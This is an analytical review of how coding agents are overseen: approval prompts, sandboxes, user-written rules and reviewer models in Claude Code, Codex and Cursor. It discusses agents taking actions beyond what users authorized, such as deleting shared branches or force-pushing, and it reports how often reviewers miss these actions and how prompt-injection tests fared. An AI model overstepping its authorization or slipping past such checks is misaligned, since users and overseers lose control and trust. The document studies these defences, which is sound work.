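When the AI identified the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its recommendation followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people using the forcing designs (p = 0.003). The share who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 27% with the forcing designs. People working without AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so the forcing designs recovered a little less than half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. For the complete decision, which included choosing the replacement, over-reliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a difference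 that could be due to chance. None of the forcing designs clearly beat the others.

Across all questions, people did about equally well with and without the forcing designs (57% and 56% for finding the right ingredient). Since forcing helped when the AI was wrong, it probably hurt slightly when the AI was right. A rough estimate from the rounded averages is that people then found the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. This suggests that friction in approval prompts can make users refuse more good actions as well as more bad ones.

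Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people disliked the designs that protected them best. The evidence is mainly correlational, in that people who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The group averages support the trade-off only weakly. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 out of 5), but the small drops in trust and in willingness to use the system weren't statistically significant.

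It's unclear how well these results apply to agents. Each participant answered 12 scored questions per design, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of them. A developer may see hundreds of prompts before a harmful one, and by then may have learned to get past the extra step without thinking. Longer studies of warnings that are hard to ignore have had mixed results. In the three-week experiment on app permissions, people kept heeding warnings that changed in appearance. But the Tesla drivers learned to satisfy the car's reminders and looked away from the road more often than before.

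Even if forcing works for commands, it would be too expensive to use everywhere. If a user's time is worth $60 an hour, a 30-second wait costs $0.50. Suppose the wait raises the user's detection rate by 16 percentage points, the same as the fall in over-reliance in the meal experiment, and a missed harmful action costs $1,000. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, the wait prevents an average of $0.16 of loss per prompt, which is less than it costs. If one in 100 is harmful, it prevents $1.60. A delay could make sense before a change to a live database, but not before every test run.

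### Asking less often

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains how sandboxing reduces permission prompts in Claude Code. The operating system lets commands read and change files in the working folder but blocks changes elsewhere. Network traffic goes through a separate program that allows connections only to approved sites. Commands that stay within these limits run without a prompt.

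A sandbox needs to limit both network and file access. An agent with unrestricted network access could send out a stolen login key, and one with unrestricted file access could change the system to escape the sandbox.

Anthropic says that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. It doesn't say how it counted them or whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's own use of Codex, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have required the user's approval. Both figures come from staff at the companies that make the tools, and they depend on the work and on how people configure the sandbox.

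Sandboxes can also create the friction they are supposed to remove. In 41 of the 290 incident reports, the researchers found that the sandbox did not suit the work. Some sandboxes blocked test suites or stopped programs from building. Tools then offer to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, repeated offers push users to disable the protection entirely. Anthropic says that its engineers have put most effort into this kind of containment, and that "many of the most surprising security failures have occurred" there.

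Making actions reversible is another way to reduce confirmation prompts. The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. It still requires the user's approval before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak. On 11 test tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer interactions than the usual setup and matched its 99% success rate.

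This lets the user decide after seeing what happened to the files, which is easier to judge than a command. But the user still has to notice any problem in the final review, and people in the experiment on silent defects often failed to.

### Asking at the right moment

Zhou and colleagues had people check simulated agents either at intermediate points or only at the end. They found that intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. An early error spoils everything the agent does afterwards, so catching it avoids a lot of repeated work. Each check was also 38% quicker, because participants had to look at only the most recent steps.

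The simulated agents got between 87.5% and 93% of steps right, depending on the task, and six of each participant's seven trials contained an error. An agent that gets 91% of steps right completes 12 steps without a mistake only 32% of the time, while one that gets 99.9% right would complete them without a mistake 99% of the time, so the same checkpoints would mostly add delay.

The schedule in the experiment also accounted only for time. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding mandatory checkpoints before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. That is sensible, since even a rare mistake can do serious harm, but they didn't test it.

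A system could instead learn when to ask. *Hedwig*, a prototype coding agent, scores each proposed action using 13 features, including the size of the change, whether it affects security and how the developer answered similar requests. In the published example, Hedwig runs actions scoring above 0.90 silently, runs those between 0.20 and 0.90 but flags them for the developer to inspect afterwards, and prompts the developer about those below 0.20. Prompts become less likely for a minor file after the developer approves five changes to it, and more likely for a more important file after three refusals.

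The evaluation used two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive, instead of real users. Hedwig was trained on 20 made-up decisions from each, then run on two small tasks once each. A language model judged which changes the cautious developer would want to review. Hedwig asked six times and covered all four of those changes. Claude Code, with written instructions to ask about such changes, asked twice and missed two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig asked four times, although the language model judged no questions necessary. The test shows that Hedwig responds to past decisions, but not that it would protect users better.

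Past approvals are hard to interpret. Hedwig treats an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that a developer wants fewer interruptions. Claude Code users approve between 93% and 97% of requests, so a typical user would pass that threshold whether or not they read the prompts. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes and lets them withdraw permissions, which offers some protection. Nobody has yet tested whether those features can distinguish earned trust from careless approval.

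### Rules that users write in advance

If clicks don't reliably show what users want, an agent could ask users for rules before it starts work. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* tested this in August 2026, in a 113-person experiment that simulated a day of 18 actions, seven of them out of scope.

Some participants answered every prompt, and others had a model filter their requests. Another 35 set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

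| | Approve every action | Model filters requests | User-written rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Out-of-scope actions blocked | 59.7% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Out-of-scope requests approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the rule-writers blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with the model (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules cut prompts by about 40% without clearly saving time.

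The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for ten. The agent attempted 245 out-of-scope actions. "Never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 went to participants, who approved 133. So about 90% of the out-of-scope actions that went ahead had a participant's explicit approval.

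Choosing "ask" was understandable, because participants couldn't know in advance what a "never" rule would block. For private information, it would have blocked two unwanted actions and nothing useful. In the other categories, however, "never" rules blocked 11 actions the agent needed to take to do its job.

The rule-writers' high approval rate is harder to explain. Selection may be part of the reason, because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts, leaving more permissive participants to answer them. But selection can't explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes everything the "never" rules blocked. Writing rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the danger, but the questionnaire doesn't clearly support this, as participants in all three groups reported similarly high control.

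The proportion of out-of-scope actions doesn't explain the result either. They made up 39% of prompts for people asked to approve every action, who refused 60% of them. Rule-writers refused 33% when the share was 52%, and people with the model refused 54% when it was 70%. If a higher share of out-of-scope actions made people more careful, the group with the model should have had the highest refusal rate.

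All 31 rule-writers who saw the fairly harmless request to phone the airport approved it. Excluding that request, rule-writers still approved 61% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 32% among people who were asked to approve each action.

Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, because the study placed all later recruits in the rules group. Among the 94 people who were randomly assigned at the start, the gap between the rules group and the group that approved every action was 25.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The day was also short and had no real consequences, and the four categories may have been too broad for people to want firm rules. Narrower rules, such as one for payments to a particular shop, might work better.

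### How many prompts, where, and what they should show

Designers have more advice available than tested results.

| | What studies have measured | Advice that still needs testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | Sandboxing cut prompts by 84% at Anthropic, but people who saw ten prompts didn't refuse more out-of-scope actions than people who saw 18 | Keep prompts few enough for users to read them all |
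| Placement | Intermediate checkpoints saved time when agents made early errors | Always ask before an action that nobody can undo |
| Content | Making people think before accepting advice reduced some over-reliance | Show what a command will do to files and accounts |

The comparison of 10 and 18 prompts comes from a short session. A more direct test would give developers the same harmful requests mixed with either 20 or 200 harmless ones. To test whether a prompt's content matters, researchers could show some people the command and others the effects of the same command.

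The study of user-written rules also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This would be convenient, but the action would go ahead even if the user were away from the screen, whereas an ordinary prompt would block it by default. Countdowns are therefore reasonable for moving a calendar event but unsuitable for sending a file to a stranger.

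The same study suggests turning repeated approvals into a narrow rule, such as permission to message one recipient, and asking the user to confirm it. This is better than learning silently from clicks, but a user who approves everything by reflex may approve the rule too.

### Mandated oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and credit scoring, but would usually not include an ordinary coding agent. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The design must also enable them to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

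These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July moved the dates for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

Knowing about automation bias may not do much to prevent careless approval, since people can gradually stop paying attention to prompts without realizing it. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching clinicians about bias did. If the same is true for AI, a provider would reduce over-reliance more by changing the interface than by describing automation bias in a manual.

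Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Its closest rule to that covers remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database. Two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Wang and colleagues make the fullest argument for keeping people involved. Instructions such as "fix this bug" are too vague to show which actions the user would accept. Some of the missing information, such as which files a person considers private, may not be in the conversation, so even a perfect model couldn't recover it. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may also be able to manipulate a model that checks it. A person who approves an action expresses their intention directly. The experiment with user-written rules partly supports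 this argument, since approving every action blocked more out-of-scope behaviour than the other approaches did.

However, a click doesn't always show what a user wants. Before the simulated day began, participants in that experiment said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the actions. In 56 cases, rule-writers later received a prompt for an action they had answered "never" to, and they approved it in 24. They may have changed their minds once they saw the context, or they may have stopped thinking about what they wanted.

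Requiring approval for every action would also take a lot of time. At ten seconds each, a person would need about 28 hours to approve the 10,000 Codex actions in OpenAI's snapshot, but only two hours to approve the 720 that left the sandbox. Wang and colleagues consider current approval systems badly flawed, so their argument supports human control over important decisions more than it supports a prompt for every command.

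A rule requiring users to approve every action would be easy to enforce on paper, because a company could show a log of approvals. But the log would make users appear responsible for actions they hadn't understood. Regulators who want effective oversight could ask companies for other evidence, such as how often the people overseeing a system refuse harmful requests that testers inserted among the ordinary ones.

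## What changes when another model does the confirming?

A reviewer model should avoid the loss of attention that repeated prompts seem to cause in people. But it makes other mistakes, mostly about what the user has agreed to, and does much worse on vague requests than on clear ones. Since August 2026, many people have started work under a reviewer model without choosing to, which makes their settings weaker evidence of trust.

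### How auto mode handles an action

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches", an example that Anthropic adapted from its own incident log. (A branch is a separate line of work in a project under version control.) In auto mode, each action the agent proposes goes through the same steps:

1. Fixed rules come first. A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and a narrow allow-rule lets it run.
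2. Read-only actions, such as listing the branches, run without review. So do most edits inside the working folder.
3. The reviewer model judges nearly everything else. Here the agent picks out branches on the shared server whose names match a pattern, and proposes to delete them all.
4. If the reviewer allows the action, it runs. If not, the agent receives a reason and either looks for a safer way, such as deleting only the copies on the developer's machine, or asks the developer.

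The reviewer should block this deletion, because nobody can easily undo it and the developer may have meant only the local branches.

The review Anthropic described in March 2026 has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. Only actions that fail this stage go to the second, where the model reasons before deciding. In the company's tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of overreaching ones. Adding the second stage cut wrong blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, so the final design causes less disruption but carries more risk.

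The reviewing model sees the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and most of the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the output of the agent's commands, which could include hostile text from a web page. But without that output, if the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", which the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or made it up.

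Users can lift many blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but they have to be specific. According to Anthropic, "you can force-push" isn't enough to allow a force push, which overwrites the history on a server. The user also has to name the branch, and the permission normally covers one action. If the user writes "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until the user lifts the restriction. But in a long session, Claude Code condenses the conversation and may lose that message, so a deny rule is safer.

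After the reviewer model blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and approval prompts resume. If the reviewer returns no decision, the action doesn't run.

Codex's reviewer sees only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that it allowed 713 of the 720 requests in OpenAI's snapshot of 10,000 actions. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

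Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that nobody can judge a command like "python script.py" without knowing what the script contains. Claude Code's reviewer can consider a script that the agent wrote earlier in the session, but it apparently can't read one that existed before the session. Cursor's approach should catch more dangerous scripts, though it presumably also exposes the reviewer to hostile text in the files it opens.

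### Why the published error rates aren't comparable

All three companies have published figures for their own reviewers.

| Product | Measure | Sample | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | 10,000 actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% |
| | Real overreaching actions missed | 52 actions | 17% |
| | Synthetic attempts to send out data missed | 1,000 attempts | 5.7% |
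| Codex | Requests to leave the sandbox approved | Internal traffic, size not given | 99.1% |
| | Synthetic overreaching actions refused | Size not given | 90.3% |
| Cursor | Reviewed actions blocked | Users' sessions, size not given | About 4% |
| | Chats with at least one interruption | Users' sessions, size not given | About 7% |

Codex's reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and Claude Code's missed 17%, but these rates are hard to compare because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. On its own synthetic cases, Anthropic's reviewer missed only 5.7%. The 17% is also imprecise because it represents about nine misses in only 52 real overreaching actions, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

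Those 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The reviewer may do worse on those, since whatever hides them from people could also hide them from a model.

Reviewers' block rates have different denominators. In OpenAI's snapshot, seven refusals are 1% of requests to leave the sandbox but only 0.07% of all actions. Cursor's 4% is a share of reviewed actions only, and it includes correct blocks. Gomes and McPeak describe a test set of 6,122 labelled examples from internal use, plus synthetic dangerous ones, but they don't publish how many dangerous actions the reviewer caught. Without that number, readers can't tell from the 4% block rate how good the reviewer is.

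OpenAI's 99.1% has a different weakness, because it measures how often the reviewer approved requests that users had also approved. Users approve nearly everything, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved even most of the dangerous commands. Agreement with users therefore mainly shows that the reviewer rarely blocks actions they would approve.

People often disagree about what a user has authorized. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged 106 changes an agent might make during office tasks. They reached no clear majority on 28 of them, and 75 of their 318 individual answers were "unsure". On the other 78, the majority agreed with the researchers' label 72 times. The sample deliberately covered many kinds of trap, so authorization is probably clearer in ordinary work. Still, a reviewing model's error rate depends heavily on whether the testers include cases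 like those 28, and on who decides the right answer.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its reviewer had recognized the danger but treated something the user said as permission. For example, it might take a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of changes submitted for others to review) as permission for a force push. Anthropic says it hasn't found a fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. It also says that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every action carefully.

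### What outside tests found

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or the risk wasn't. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode allowed 81.0% of those that exceeded what the user had authorized (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%).

Part of the problem was that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the reviewer, because they were edits to files inside the project. Such an edit can have the same effect as a command that the reviewer would have checked. The reviewer also couldn't tell good actions from bad on these tasks. Of the 160 actions it saw, it blocked 29.7% of the overreaching ones and 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

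Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose the tasks to be ambiguous. They also tested an early version. Anthropic has since changed the default reviewer from Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more information, including whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Still, the result shows that users can learn little from a single miss rate, because the same reviewer may protect somebody who writes precise instructions very differently from somebody who writes "tidy this up".

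In August, Anthropic reported two tests by outside organizations it had worked with. In one, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it, but the 7% includes attacks Anthropic had seen. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over.

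The other test, by Trajectory Labs, covered prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. The company tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. This is only weak evidence that the reviewer stops such attacks, because an average of just 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

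The ten attempts at each scenario are probably not independent. If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the success rate below about 0.4% by the 3/n rule. Counting only the 72 separate scenarios raises that limit to about 4% for a new kind of attack.

Codex did worse in the same test. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 5.83% of the time under Auto-review and 19.03% in Full Access mode. The rate under Auto-review is about 69% lower, but Full Access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may not account for the whole difference. Anthropic paid for the test and notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

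Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that the reviewer still missed 11% of the commands in the experiment with testers, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. He doubts that any version of auto mode could catch an attack hidden inside software that the agent has a plausible reason to install. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

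*Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a more general problem with attack tests: they record only what the agent tried to do. Suppose a user asks an agent to update a rent payment, and the reviewer would also let the agent redirect another payment to a stranger. If the agent never tries this, an ordinary test counts the session as safe, but the reviewer would still allow the redirect if a later agent or attack tried it.

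Sharma and colleagues queried five defences, including auto mode, about actions the agent hadn't proposed. They used 97 harmless tasks and gave more weight to permissions that could do more harm. Two defences left almost the same amount of unneeded permission open, but the share of tasks the agent completed differed by 37 percentage points between them, so strictness and usefulness don't simply trade off against each other. The scores also changed when the researchers repeated the same queries.

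### Do reviewed sessions contain less harm?

All these tests used selected or invented actions. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026, from accounts whose holders had agreed to let the company use their data. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A model then scored each one on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database.

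Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share was also lower in auto mode at the other severity levels the company tested.

But these are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. The article doesn't say how often sessions in each mode were flagged, and that could reverse the result. In this example only the two percentages of flagged sessions are real:

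| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 (6.3%) | 72 (2.4%) |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.072% |

Auto mode looks much safer among flagged sessions here but slightly worse overall. This would require the safety systems to flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as sessions with prompts. That is plausible, because sessions without prompts tend to run longer and so contain more actions that could trigger a flag. But longer sessions also give the agent more chances to do harm, so a comparison per action might favour auto mode by even more.

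People also chose their own modes, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Some users keep manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes to live systems. This could produce the whole gap if, for example, serious harm occurred in 10% of flagged sessions on live systems and 1% of other flagged sessions, whatever the mode. Work on live systems would then have to make up 59% of the flagged manual sessions and 16% of the flagged auto mode sessions. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

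The manual sessions may also include more work by weaker agents, because auto mode doesn't support some older models, such as Opus 4.5. It's unclear whether a "manually approved" session could include commands that broad allow-rules let through. Auto mode suspends those rules, so the comparison may partly be between commands a model reviewed and commands nobody reviewed.

The gap between 6.3% and 2.4% is still some evidence for auto mode, since it is wide and in the same direction as the result of the experiment with testers. But I wouldn't read it as the effect of switching.

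The change of default on 14 August allows a better test. Anthropic could take people who had never set a mode and compare all their sessions before and after that date. The default for enterprise customers didn't change that day, so their sessions would show what else was changing at the time. Assigning new accounts to a mode at random would be an even better test.

### Does auto mode raise output?

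Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that have adopted auto mode, the people who use it submit about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't say whether those same people submitted fewer before they switched. Developers who use agents heavily have the most confirmation prompts to avoid, so they are likely to adopt auto mode first.

Suppose heavy users submit ten pull requests a month and light users five, whichever mode they use. If heavy users make up 75% of the people in auto mode and 40% of the others, auto-mode users average 8.75 pull requests and the others 7, a 25% difference even though auto mode has no effect. Even if both groups had the same mix of users, the count wouldn't settle how much useful work people did, because pull requests vary in size and colleagues may reject them.

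Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. This is more believable as an effect of auto mode, because removing prompts removes interruptions almost by definition. But it measures how long the agent works uninterrupted, not what the user gets from that time. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro describes a more concrete benefit. He started an agent at 10 p.m., it ran until 5 a.m., and he had three pull requests in the morning.

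Vorwerck also reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company, included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. That could be right, but wrong blocks alone might produce about the same figure. If the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, a session with 25 actions has a 9.5% chance of at least one wrong block.

### How auto mode became the default

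Anthropic launched auto mode on 24 March 2026 as a preview for its Team plan and made it available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August, Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that auto mode had that day become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had saved a different default kept it, though some were asked once about switching.

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that auto mode was the starting mode on only three plans on 26 August, but on every plan by 12 November. Only automated runs and organizations specially configured for American health-privacy law start in Manual mode. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week, again starting with the Pro, Max and Team plans. Cursor has made its Auto-review the default for new users, while existing users have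 to turn it on.

Anthropic still requires human confirmation for some actions. On 21 October it introduced Claude Duet, an agent that handles everyday business for its user. According to Inc. Russia, the same reviewer that protects Claude Code checks Duet's actions, but Duet still asks before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. These actions are rarer than shell commands and easier to describe, so confirming them is less of a burden. They also often affect other people, so a mistake may do more harm.

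### What staying in auto mode shows

Before August, people using Claude Code in auto mode had usually chosen it, but now they may just have kept the default. Suppose 20% of users would choose auto mode under any default, 15% would choose Manual, and 65% would keep whichever setting they found. Making auto mode the default would then raise its share from 20% to 85% without any change in users' trust.

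Because new accounts now start without most prompts, the rise with experience in Anthropic's February curve could flatten or disappear after August, even if people's trust develops as before. Researchers who extend the curve would have to separate sessions in bypass mode, sessions in which the user chose auto mode, and sessions that started in auto mode by default.

Leaving auto mode is now more informative than staying in it, especially when people leave it only for certain tasks. The engineer at Nuro uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to approving each step when Claude reviews a colleague's pull request for him. Vorwerck also describes an engineer at Gusto who checks each command by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Both seem to decide how closely to check based on how much harm a mistake could do. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so the examples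 show that people can use the modes selectively but aren't evidence that most do.

Users also have to judge two systems, the agent and the reviewer. If one action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions, about one action in 5,900 does harm. On vaguer tasks, the agent might overreach once in 100 actions and the reviewer might miss 70% of those, as in the test by Ji and colleagues. Harm would then occur about once in 143 actions, 41 times as often. A user who has learned that auto mode is safe on well-defined tasks could easily miss this increase, because the agent and the reviewer both get worse on the same kind of request.

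Users can also learn quite quickly how annoying the reviewer is, but they learn very little about how much it misses. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, a user would see a wrong block about every 250 actions, with a notification each time. Misses are much rarer, at one action in 5,900, and the user may never find out about them. The engineer at Gusto said that when auto mode stopped him, "it made sense". That is a good reason to think its blocks are sensible, but it isn't evidence about what it let through.

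The remaining prompts may work better than the old ones, because many now appear only after the reviewer has blocked several actions. That makes them rarer and a stronger sign of danger. However, approving the action also turns auto mode back on, which gives a busy user a reason to click Yes. Nobody seems to have tested how carefully people read these prompts. Anthropic could repeat its experiment with a dangerous command in one of these prompts.
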